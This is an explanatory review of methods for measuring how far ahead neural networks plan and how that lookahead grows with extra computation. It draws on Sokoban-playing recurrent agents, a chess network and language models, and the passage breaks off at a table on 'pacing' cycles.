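# Lookahead depth that grows with thinking time: how to measure it and how to report it

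## Lookahead depth, Sokoban and extra thinking time

Lookahead depth is the number of future steps a system considers when choosing its current action. It is easy to find for a conventional game-playing program, because a programmer wrote the routine that counts the steps. A neural network that learned by trial and error has no such routine, so researchers have to infer its lookahead depth from its behaviour or internal activity. Some networks also look further ahead when they run more computation before acting, so a single number can't fully describe their lookahead depth.

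Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of this kind, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They built levels around a corridor with one entrance. A box and a target square lie at the far end, and a second target lies on the entrance square. The agent starts beside another box, which it can push straight onto the second target. This push looks like progress but permanently blocks the corridor. In five example levels with corridors of length 14, the agent failed every time when it had to move at once, but solved all five when it was first given five thinking steps. In a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and its chosen move has no effect.

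The network's weights were the same in both trials, but the route that the researchers could read from its internal activity was different. Over the thinking steps, this route grew backwards from the far box until it reached the entrance, and the agent's intended first move then changed. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in an agent they had trained separately. Its internal plan became longer and more accurate over the first few thinking steps.

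So the number of steps these agents look ahead can only be given for a stated compute budget, meaning the amount of computation allowed before the action. Similarly, a chess program searches deeper with a minute for its move than with a second, so a quoted search depth means little without the time.

### Plans and searches

A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside a network or written in its reasoning. For the internal kind, Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter test. Let z_t be the network's internal state at time t, s_k a possible state of the puzzle at a later time k, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. The network causally represents a plan if two conditions hold. First, m predicts the later actions well enough from these inputs:

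a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average, for k > t.

Second, editing z_t changes the later actions in the way that m predicts. Because the later state is one of the inputs, the plan doesn't have to specify when each action happens. A map that assigns a push direction to each square of the board is enough, since it gives a box's next direction wherever the box is at time k.

By the same paper's definition, a search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

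Whether the Sokoban agents search in this sense is unsettled. Bush and colleagues saw routes form, prove impossible and give way to longer ones. They thought this strongly resembled bidirectional search, in which routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value attached to each plan and found none. The benefit of thinking steps also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search.

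A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), complicates that conclusion. It found two candidate routes for one box active at the same time, with the stronger suppressing the weaker. The network therefore selects among competing plans, but it is less clear that it selects by value, because the activations do not depend on a route's length, and the route that first connects the box to its target tends to be selected.

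Lookahead depth can be measured without settling this dispute. A network that extends a single plan may take account of a push forty steps away, while a search over hundreds of alternatives may stop after three steps. But the distinction affects how to interpret the benefit of extra computation. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who introduced these agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, judged planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that performance should improve with additional thinking time. A system could meet that criterion by comparing more plans of the same length, without looking further ahead.

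### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, even though the game continues.

This is why planning ahead matters in the game. Where moves are reversible, a short-sighted agent can correct a mistake by taking a detour, and it can keep computing as it moves. In Sokoban, it has to finish the relevant computation before it makes a push that leaves the level unsolvable. The training rewards can also encourage short-sighted pushes. In the set-up of Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent gains 1 for each box it places on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 for taking a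 box off a target and 0.1 for each move. Placing a box on a target therefore earns 1 immediately, even if the push makes the level unsolvable and forfeits the 10. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

Most of the experiments use levels from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Every level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, so the playable area is 8 by 8.

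| Set | Number of levels | How the researchers selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test | Directly from a random level generator |
| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation | A small agent failed to solve them in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | A larger agent failed to solve them in ten attempts |

Guez and colleagues erased the small agent's memory at every turn, and it solved about 95 percent of the unfiltered levels. The larger agent kept its memory and had trained on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85 percent. A level is labelled "medium" or "hard" because an earlier network failed to solve it, and the labels don't measure how many steps ahead a solver must look. The medium levels are those that a network with no memory between turns failed to solve, so they are more likely to show a benefit from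 carrying computation over from one turn to the next. A gain measured on them may not hold for Sokoban levels in general.

### The DRC(3,3) agent

The agents in these studies belong to a family that Guez and colleagues named the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). They learn through model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights in response to rewards without giving it a model of the game or a planning routine.

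The network's layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same three-by-three filter at every position on the board, so information travels mostly between neighbouring squares. They are also recurrent, meaning that each keeps a hidden state, a memory that it updates every time it runs. Each position in this memory corresponds to a square on the board. Each layer also receives a summary of its previous output pooled over the whole board, which lets information travel faster between distant squares.

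DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times in each environment step, which is one turn of the game in which the agent sees the board and makes one move. One run through the stack is a tick. The agent that researchers have studied most is DRC(3,3), with three layers and three ticks. If f stands for one tick, i_t for the encoded image of the board at step t, and s_(t−1) for the hidden state left over from the previous step, then the new hidden state is

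s_t = f(f(f(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t), i_t).

A small readout network turns the last layer's output into a move. The first layer in each tick also receives the last layer's output from the previous tick, so the recurrent layers form a chain of nine. These are the agent's serial layers, which it must compute one after another before it acts.

Thinking steps are useful because the term s_(t−1) lets the agent continue from its previous state when it sees the same board again. Five thinking steps add 15 ticks, or 45 serial layers, before the first real move. Guez and colleagues found that such steps raised performance on medium levels by about 5 percent.

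A feedforward network has no hidden state to carry over, and its serial computation is fixed. Given the same board twice, it repeats the same computation, so thinking steps cannot help it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one for comparison, a residual network (ResNet) with nine blocks of three convolutions each. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet too, but any plan has to form within a single pass.

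### Layer counts and discount factors

Papers on neural networks often use "depth" for the number of layers, which is different from lookahead depth: a network with more layers does not necessarily look further ahead. The ResNet just described has 27 convolutions in series and more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3), which has nine serial recurrent layers per environment step. After two billion training steps, the ResNet solved 59 percent of the medium validation levels and DRC(3,3) solved 77 percent. Solve rates are only indirect evidence about lookahead, and the carried-over hidden state probably explains part of the gap, since the DRC agent has run ninety serial layers by its tenth move. The number of layers limits how much step-by-step work a network can do before it answers, but does not show how much of that work concerns future moves.

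The discount factor used in training is also easy to misread. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

G_t = R_t + γR_(t+1) + γ²R_(t+2) + …,

in which a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value. Guez and colleagues set γ to 0.97 because a smaller value made training more stable, and Taufeeque and colleagues kept it. The weights then add up to 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33, which gives an effective reward horizon of about 33 steps. That figure describes how the training objective weighs rewards. It says nothing about how far the trained agent looks.

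Rewards more than 33 steps away still count. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 22 percent of its value, so the 10 points for finishing a level are worth about 2.2 at that distance, more than the single point for an immediate push onto a target. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict their agent's box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90 percent accuracy. In 2025, they found that the activations representing a path in the same network do not appear to correspond to discounted reward. The agent's plan also changes when it gets five thinking steps instead of none, even though the discount factor stays the same.

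### Looped transformers and chain of thought

Carrying a hidden state from turn to turn is one way to get more computation from fixed weights. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, normally applies each of its layers once. A looped transformer instead passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times, and each pass is called a loop iteration. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which a four-layer block runs eight times, which gives 32 serial layers with about an eighth of the parameters of an ordinary 32-layer transformer.

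Designs differ in what they repeat. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes looping the whole stack, looping only a group of middle layers, and looping each layer before moving on to the next. Two models with the same number of iterations may therefore run their layers in different orders.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model generates text in small units called tokens, and each token requires another pass through the network, which can draw on the text so far. A longer chain of thought therefore uses more computation with the same weights. A plan may appear in the text, in the network's activations or in both. Researchers still disagree about whether longer written reasoning leads to deeper lookahead.

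### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for plans inside a network using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would push a box off that square and, if so, the direction of the next such push. The smallest probes used only the activations at that square and had 160 parameters, which left them little capacity to compute a route themselves. Probes given the raw board instead of the activations performed far worse, so the agent's own computation must have supplied most of the information.

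A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by editing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. The two methods can give very different results for the same agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe on the agent's own future movements and another on the future movements of the boxes. The agent-movement probe scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, yet edits based on it redirected the agent in only about 7 percent of cases. The box-movement probe scored 86, and edits based on it worked in 49 percent of cases on average.

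The first probe's weakness may come partly from the test. Taufeeque and colleagues later pointed out that the representation of the agent's own path matters only while the agent is not pushing a box, and their tests had not separated those moments. Even so, a depth figure based on the agent-movement probe alone could include many future steps that have little influence on the agent's next move.

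## Deciding what to count as lookahead depth

Researchers have measured lookahead depth in at least five ways. Three use a network's activations: how far ahead a probe can predict moves, how long a connected plan the probe can find, and how far ahead a planned step can be while editing it still changes the current move. The fourth uses only behaviour and measures depth by the most demanding problem the system can solve. The fifth, for language models that reason in text, counts the moves in the longest line of play they write down. These measures can give five different depths for the same system, and extra computation may increase some but not others.

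### How far ahead a probe can predict

Probe depth is the greatest distance at which a probe's predictions stay above a chosen accuracy. If A(k) is the accuracy for moves k steps away and θ is the threshold, then

probe depth = the largest k such that A(j) ≥ θ for every tested distance j ≤ k.

To compute lookahead depth, researchers record complete games, go back k steps from each move, and check whether a probe could predict that move from the activations at that earlier step.

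The most often quoted depth figure for Sokoban is of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe on DRC(3,3) to predict box pushes square by square. On hard Boxoban levels, the probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The 50-step figure describes how far ahead the agent looks after it has had time to compute, not when it first sees a level. The researchers excluded the first five steps of each episode from the probe's data because the plan was still forming. DRC(3,3) runs 15 ticks in those five steps, so the figure assumes at least that much computation. It also combines moments from the whole rest of the episode, when the agent had done very different amounts of computation. A probe whose data excludes the early states may also fail to detect a plan at the earliest ticks, even if one exists.

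The figure has other limits. It is calculated from box moves that happened, so it does not fall when the probe predicts a push that never happens. Only episodes longer than 50 steps can contribute to it, and the median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 steps. The box probe also captures only part of a plan, because it leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will walk between them.

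Probe accuracy needs a baseline too, because some future moves are easy to guess. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested linear probes that predict the token k places ahead in ordinary text. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no longer clearly better than guessing from token frequencies. In Sokoban, a box beside a target will often end up on it, and a probe can learn this from the board without access to the network. Bush and colleagues used probes on the raw board as their baseline but scored near and distant moves together, whereas a depth figure needs a separate baseline at each distance.

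The result also depends on which activations the researchers read. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan from individual channels of the hidden state, each of which holds one number per square. They scored each channel by its AUC, the probability that its activation is higher in a case where the move will happen than in one where it won't. Some channels had a high AUC only for moves up to about 10 steps away, while others kept a high AUC for later moves, until the end of the episode. Researchers who read only the short-term channels would have concluded that the network plans about 10 steps ahead.

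### The F1 score

The 50-step probe has an overall F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted pushes that happen, with recall, the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is more informative than plain accuracy here, because most squares will never have a box pushed off them. Suppose boxes will leave 10 of the 64 playable squares. A probe that predicts "never" everywhere is correct on 54 squares, or 84 percent, but finds none of the pushes, so its F1 score for pushes is zero.

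An F1 score mixes predictions about the next push with predictions about pushes dozens of steps away, so it doesn't measure depth and can rise even if only the near predictions improve. F1 scores from different papers also may not be comparable. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the yes-or-no judgements about every possible answer into one score. Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the scores for the separate answers, so a rare direction counts as much as the common answer "never".

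### The choice of threshold

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a box probe on their ResNet, which has no memory between steps. The probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80 percent accuracy. Both networks therefore reach 50 steps with an 80 percent threshold, but only DRC(3,3) does with a 90 percent threshold. The comparison is rough because the two probes used levels of different difficulty.

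The threshold can also determine whether depth seems to grow with computation. Here is an invented example, in which one agent acts with a small and a large compute budget:

| Distance of the move, in steps | Probe accuracy, small budget | Probe accuracy, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

With a 90 percent threshold, the depth is 10 steps at both budgets, because accuracy at 20 steps reaches only 89 percent. With an 80 percent threshold, the depth rises from 10 steps to 40. From the same data, one researcher could report no growth and another a fourfold increase, even though accuracy improved at every distance.

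The problem arises partly because the example tests only four distances. Linear interpolation would put the 90 percent crossing at about 11 steps for the small budget and 18 for the large one, so some growth appears at that threshold too. At 80 percent, the small budget gives about 18 steps and the large one at least 40, since its accuracy is still above the threshold at the furthest distance tested. It is safer to publish the accuracy at every distance and to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

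### The length of the connected plan

Plan length is the number of steps in the plan that a probe finds at one moment. Taufeeque and colleagues computed it in two ways. One adds up the lengths of the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that start at the boxes. The other counts every square where the probe predicts a push, whether or not that push connects to anything.

Both totals cover all the boxes on the board, so a plan length of 20 could be one route of 20 pushes or four routes of five pushes each. Only the single route would suggest that the agent looks 20 pushes ahead.

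The two totals can also grow at different times. Suppose a box is 12 pushes from its target, and the network has worked out the first four pushes and the last five. The chain measure gives 4 and the square count gives 9. Once the network fills in the three missing pushes, both give 12, so the chain measure jumps by eight although only three pushes were added. This matters for the Sokoban agents because they build routes from both ends.

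Neither total measures whether the plan is good, since a long chain may move a box into a dead end. Plan length is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, such as the F1 score at the same moment.

### Whether a distant step affects the present move

A probe can predict distant moves even when they don't affect the network's next move. For example, if a box can reach its target through only one corridor, a probe can predict every push along that corridor from any activation that identifies the target.

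In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use two conditions to distinguish predicting a later token from using that prediction. First, an internal feature must promote a token that the model will write only later. Second, suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. When the small language model Gemma-2-2B ended a rhyming couplet with "habit", no feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" influenced the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme only when it reached that word.

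The same model did plan in some coding tasks. In one, when it was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting a "1" that would come eight tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the "1" never appeared. The probes on ordinary text had fallen to their baseline at that same distance, so an average over ordinary text can miss plans that a model makes only for particular tasks.

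Intervention depth is the greatest distance at which editing a planned step changes the present choice more than editing unrelated activations does. The clearest examples come from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the network Leela on a puzzle and on a corrupted version of it. They then copied activations from the corrupted run into the original run, one square and layer at a time, and measured how much the odds of the correct first move fell. The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also found effects for the fifth and seventh moves, and the seventh appeared to be near the network's limit. The size of the effect varied greatly between types of puzzle, so intervention depth depends on the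 set of puzzles as well as the network.

The intervention scores for DRC(3,3) do not give a depth of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's output for a new direction to a set level, and counted how often the agent then acted accordingly. If h stands for the activations, p for the probe's weights for that direction and α for the level, the edited activations are

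h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

The average score counts each alternative direction separately. The best-case score counts a success if any of the three alternatives works without creating an obvious dead end. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels directly and compared the results with the best-case scores.

| What the researchers edited | Average score | Best-case score |
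|---|---|---|
| Box moves, through the probe | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| The agent's own moves, through the probe | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Box-movement channels | – | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | – | 53.2% |
| Two groups of channels for the next action only | – | 98.9% and 99.7% |

The best-case scores are higher partly because each case gets three attempts. But the average for box moves may be too strict a measure, because edits tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box, and an agent that plans should avoid such a push.

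The researchers edited only the square where the box or the agent currently stood, so the 82.5 percent result applies to the next push. Even combined with the 50-step prediction, it doesn't show that pushes 50 steps away influence the present move. The channels with the highest intervention scores encode only the agent's next action, so a high score isn't evidence of long lookahead.

There is some evidence that the agent relies on longer-range information. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan-carrying channels had kept from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. But this erased information about near and distant moves together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the distant ones.

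Bush and colleagues came closer to testing distant steps. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. In both sets, they edited the agent's internal state to mark the squares along the short route as ones that would never be used, and added an arrow at the start of the long one. When they made these edits to the third layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8 percent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. Bush and colleagues did not measure how far away an edited square could be and still matter. Their 98.8 percent for the agent's path is also much higher than the 7.1 percent in the table, but they used simple, handmade levels and repeated the edits over many steps, whereas the scores in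 the table come from standard levels.

A failed edit is weak evidence that a network ignores a step. Editing one square leaves the old plan in place on the others, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this contradiction caused some of their failed edits. They also found that very strong edits could make the agent act randomly. Intervention depth can therefore be too low.

### The most demanding problem a system solves

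A problem's required lookahead is the number of steps any solver must work out before it can make the first choice correctly. A system's solved depth is the highest required lookahead at which it still succeeds above a set rate, when tested on a series of problems with increasing required lookahead.

The corridor levels form such a series. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14, and checked how much thinking time the agent needed to solve at least half of each set. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model must name the first point on the branch that leads to a given end. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the whole path between the centre and that end.

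Measuring solved depth does not require access to activations, and it tests whether the system can act on distant information. Its main weakness is that a problem may have a shortcut. Xu and colleagues excluded branches of two points because the model could name the point next to the end. In Sesodia and colleagues' task, a model follows arrows around a circle of 16 points. Fifteen steps forward lead to the same place as one step back, so no question on that circle requires more than eight steps. The corridor levels may also have a shortcut, since a rule against pushing boxes onto targets at corridor entrances would solve them at any length. But an agent with that rule would not have failed the longest corridors when it had to move immediately.

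This measure also needs a threshold, and papers set it very differently. Sesodia and colleagues use solved-chain depth, which requires 80 percent accuracy at every length up to the stated one. Xu and colleagues use latent planning capacity, which requires only that the model reliably beat guessing. With ten branches to choose from, a model that is right 20 percent of the time would fail the first test but could pass the second, given enough trials.

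A system that fails a problem may still have looked ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which general preferences from training override the look-ahead. Such a network may find the right line and still play a different move.

### The deepest line in written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can count the steps in the text. Chen, Li and colleagues did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) for a two-player game where the aim is to place four pieces in a row. They used another language model to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves it mentioned. Written depth is the number of plies on the longest branch, where a ply is one move by one player.

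This count misses anything the model works out without writing it down. It also requires the complete trace, and the proprietary models in the study returned only summaries. A bigger problem is that the written line may not affect the decision. Chen and colleagues predicted the models' moves better by ignoring everything after the first ply.

### Units

The 50 in the Sokoban result counts environment steps, many of which the agent may spend walking between boxes. Plan length counts box pushes. The chess studies count both players' moves, so the seventh move is the fourth by the network's own side. Star graphs and circles give a depth in hops, meaning steps from one point to the next.

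One experiment can give two very different distances, depending on whether you count tokens or numbers. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested how well a language model's activations predict numbers it will write later, up to 172 tokens ahead. The commas and spaces between the numbers are tokens too, so the same distance is 58 numbers.

Converting depths to a common unit would not help much, because the steps differ in difficulty. In a star graph, a node partway along a branch leads on to only one other node. A Sokoban agent has at most four moves and no opponent. A chess player usually has dozens of legal moves and must consider the replies to each. Seven plies of chess may take more work than 50 steps of Sokoban, many of which push a box in a straight line. Depths are much easier to compare within one task, using the same measure and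 threshold.

### Which measure to use

Probe depth is enough to test whether a network contains information about distant moves, as long as there is a baseline at each distance. Plan length is more useful for watching a plan form from tick to tick, because it shows which parts of the route are already there. Written depth suits questions about the text itself, such as whether a larger token allowance leads a model to write longer lines.

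None of these three can show that a system considers a distant step when it chooses its present action, which is what lookahead depth means. Showing that requires intervention depth or solved depth. Solved depth is usually easier to obtain and, unlike intervention depth, works without access to the activations. Intervention depth is better when a shortcut could explain the system's success, or when nobody knows how much lookahead the problems require.

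Solved depth is probably the best starting point for testing whether lookahead depth grows with computation, provided the problems rule out known shortcuts. Probes and interventions on the same problems can then help show whether a longer plan caused the improvement.

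## Measuring and varying the computation a model uses

A depth curve needs a measure of computation as well as depth. Researchers usually count ticks or thinking steps for Sokoban agents, loop iterations for looped transformers and reasoning tokens for language models. The same unit can represent very different amounts of computation in two systems, and the amount a system uses can differ from the budget the researcher sets.

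### Converting between units

A DRC(D,N) agent runs N ticks of D layers in every environment step, so K thinking steps add

D × N × K serial layers.

For DRC(3,3), six thinking steps add 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 serial layers. The step in which the agent moves adds another nine, so 63 serial layers precede the first move, compared with nine without thinking steps. The networks that encode the board and read out the move add the same few layers at the start and end, however many thinking steps there are.

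The amount of work in a tick varies even within this family. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9), which take one, three and nine ticks per environment step, but all three run nine serial layers per step.

Looped transformers often have layers outside the loop, which run only once. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, took a small language model with 24 layers and looped the middle 12. With T loop iterations, the model runs 12 + 12T serial layers, and its arithmetic costs (1 + T)/2 times as much as one pass through the original model. Four iterations cost 2.5 passes and eight cost 4.5, so doubling the iterations raises the cost by only 80 percent. *LoopMTP* (2026) gives the general form,

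C(T) = C_io + T × C_1,

where C_io is the cost of the parts that run once and C_1 is the cost of one iteration. Its models cost 2.49 times as much as an unlooped model of the same size at three iterations, and 7.05 times as much at nine. Each iteration therefore costs about 0.76 of an ordinary pass, on top of a fixed 0.21.

In written reasoning, each token adds a full pass through the layers, so a 24-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 24,000 layers in series. The solution may use fewer, because many tokens may contribute nothing to it. The text can also have fewer tokens than the computation has steps. In the theoretical construction of *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), a looped model writes one token for several consecutive steps and keeps the intermediate results in its hidden state.

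| Unit | Example system | Serial layers per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tick | DRC(3,3) | 3 |
| Thinking step or environment step | DRC(3,3) | 9 |
| Loop iteration | Shapiro's model, with a 12-layer loop | 12 |
| Reasoning token | Ordinary 24-layer language model | 24 |

Total arithmetic, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOPs), can be used to measure computation in all of these systems. An ordinary transformer uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, plus operations for attention, which increase with the length of the text.

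### Serial and total computation

Total arithmetic doesn't measure how much of the work has to happen in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Many easy puzzles together can take as much arithmetic as one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, whose blanks can be filled independently, but don't help with the hard one, where each blank depends on others. They criticise the literature on scaling for reporting FLOPs as a single number, as if parallel and serial work were interchangeable.

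Total arithmetic and serial chain length can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose a language model writes 100 separate solutions of 1,000 tokens each in one run, and a single solution of 10,000 tokens in another. The first run uses about ten times as much arithmetic, ignoring attention, but the second has a serial chain ten times as long. The second is more likely to succeed if the problem requires following one long line of forced moves, while the first may do better if the difficulty is finding a good idea among many short ones.

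Even within one family of models, serial depth and total computation don't grow in proportion. DRC(3,3) runs nine times as many serial recurrent layers per step as DRC(1,1), but Guez and colleagues put its total computation at only about three times as much. The difference in total computation is probably smaller because both agents use the same amount of computation to encode the board and read out a move.

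Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, approximate the total work per step as W ≈ S × P, where S is the number of serial stages and P is the work done in parallel at each stage. They timed recurrent language models that arranged 16 equal blocks in different ways. One layer of 16 parallel blocks took 0.108 milliseconds per token, and 16 layers of one block took 1.402, about 13 times as long. An ordinary transformer with 16 layers took only 0.565 milliseconds, so time is a poor substitute for counting layers. These timings are preliminary. In some designs, time depends even less on the number of serial stages. For example, the model in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) overlaps the loops of different tokens, so extra loops add less waiting time.

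Serial layers are usually the more informative unit for lookahead, since each step in a line of play depends on the one before. But counting them measures only the computation available. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which produces its output by refining noise over many steps, can't solve inherently serial problems in general if its network has a fixed number of layers, however many steps it runs. A long chain of layers therefore doesn't guarantee long lookahead. They also note that a parallel method can handle most practical instances of a problem that is inherently serial in the worst case, so a short chain doesn't always rule out long lookahead.

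### Ways to vary the budget on fixed weights

The usual way to give a recurrent agent more computation is to add thinking steps at the start of a level. Guez and colleagues added up to ten. The smallest increment this method allows is one thinking step, which is three ticks in DRC(3,3). Researchers can read the plan after every tick, but the agent was trained to act only after the third.

Researchers can force a looped transformer to run a set number of iterations. Running more iterations doesn't always help, even when the loop works perfectly. Shapiro trained a model to apply one step of a rule per iteration, such as finding who passes the ball to whom. If a question requires three steps, the answer is in the hidden state after the third iteration, and a fourth applies the rule once too often. A drop in accuracy would then show that the researchers read the answer at the wrong iteration,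 not that the model had reached its limit.

The common method for written reasoning is budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes for the model s1-32B. To shorten the reasoning, the researchers insert the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker and append the word "Wait". *SubTokenTest* (2026) combines both techniques to enforce exact budgets, from 256 to 16,384 tokens.

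Fixing the number of reasoning tokens doesn't fix the total number of tokens a model generates. When *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) limited reasoning to 500 tokens, the full responses often ran to about 2,000 or more, longer than with a limit of 1,000, because the model kept working in its answer. Forcing a model to continue reasoning can also make it less accurate. In tests on competition mathematics in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), restarting a small model made its output longer but lowered its accuracy, as it reopened parts of the problem it had already settled. If lookahead depth doesn't rise under budget forcing, the forcing itself may be the cause.

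Many commercial models instead offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. This is the least exact of these methods because it influences how long the model reasons but doesn't fix the length. The same setting can produce a few hundred tokens on one problem and many thousands on another, so the results need to include the token count for each problem. A model can also have two budgets, one for loops and one for written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) studies such a model and treats the two as complementary. To draw a depth curve for either one, researchers have to hold the other fixed.

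### Training a separate model for each budget

All these methods leave the weights unchanged. A different kind of experiment trains one model with a small budget and another with a large budget. Guez and colleagues, for example, trained a DRC(1,1) and a DRC(3,3) and tested both on Sokoban levels with seven boxes instead of four. The smaller agent's performance fell by 18.5 percent and the larger agent's by 3.5 percent.

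Such comparisons help a designer decide how to spend computation, but they can't show that a network looks further ahead when it gets more time. The two networks may have learned different strategies, and the larger one may simply recognise good pushes more reliably. A depth curve therefore requires one set of weights and can't be drawn through separately trained models. In looped transformers, the number of iterations used in training also affects what extra iterations do at test time.

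### Computation carried over from earlier moves

A recurrent agent with no thinking steps has a budget of zero only in name. It runs nine serial layers before its first move and keeps the resulting hidden state for the second. For DRC(3,3) with K thinking steps at the start, the chain of serial layers that leads to its move at environment step t has length

9 × (K + t).

A model's tenth move without thinking steps and its first move after nine thinking steps both come after 90 serial layers of computation. The two budgets are not fully equivalent, because some of the computation before the tenth move went into choosing the first nine moves.

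Anokhin and colleagues measured how much this carried-over computation can replace. They trained Sokoban agents that made a single pass through their layers per move, with 1 to 16 layers and roughly equal total work. Half of the agents kept their hidden state between moves, and the other half reset it. The table gives the share of 1,000 unfiltered test levels solved by the agents with the largest of three work budgets.

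| Layers per move | State kept between moves | State reset at every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Agents with a carried-over state needed only two to four layers, while those without one needed eight to 16 and still solved fewer levels. The decline at the bottom of the middle column may be due to the difficulty of training deep recurrent networks, which Anokhin and colleagues could not rule out. The recurrent agents also had memory components that may have given them an advantage, although a simpler design also worked best with few layers.

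Probes suggest that the shallow agents keep up by spreading their planning over several moves. At the first move, the four-layer agent had a more complete plan than the two-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and both then did about equally well. A one-layer agent narrowed the gap to an eight-layer agent in the same way but did not close it. This approach suits Sokoban, where an agent often has to walk for a while before it pushes anything. It would help much less in a task where every move posed a new problem.

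The safest place to set a low budget when measuring lookahead is the first move of a level. To test a position from the middle of a game, researchers can load it as a new level so that the agent starts with an empty hidden state.

### Pacing

The agent can also increase its own computation by making extra moves. DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. A circle of four moves adds 12 ticks, or 36 serial layers. It incurs 0.4 points in move penalties and delays later rewards, but it can be worthwhile if the longer computation prevents a push that would forfeit the 10 points for finishing.

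Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels after merging those that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps. Their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority began much later.

If the model paces to gain computation, it should do so when its plan is poor, and the plan should improve while it paces. To test this on hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues paired each step inside a cycle with a step outside any cycle, taken at the same time in another episode.

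| Measure, from the box-movement probe | In cycles | Outside cycles |
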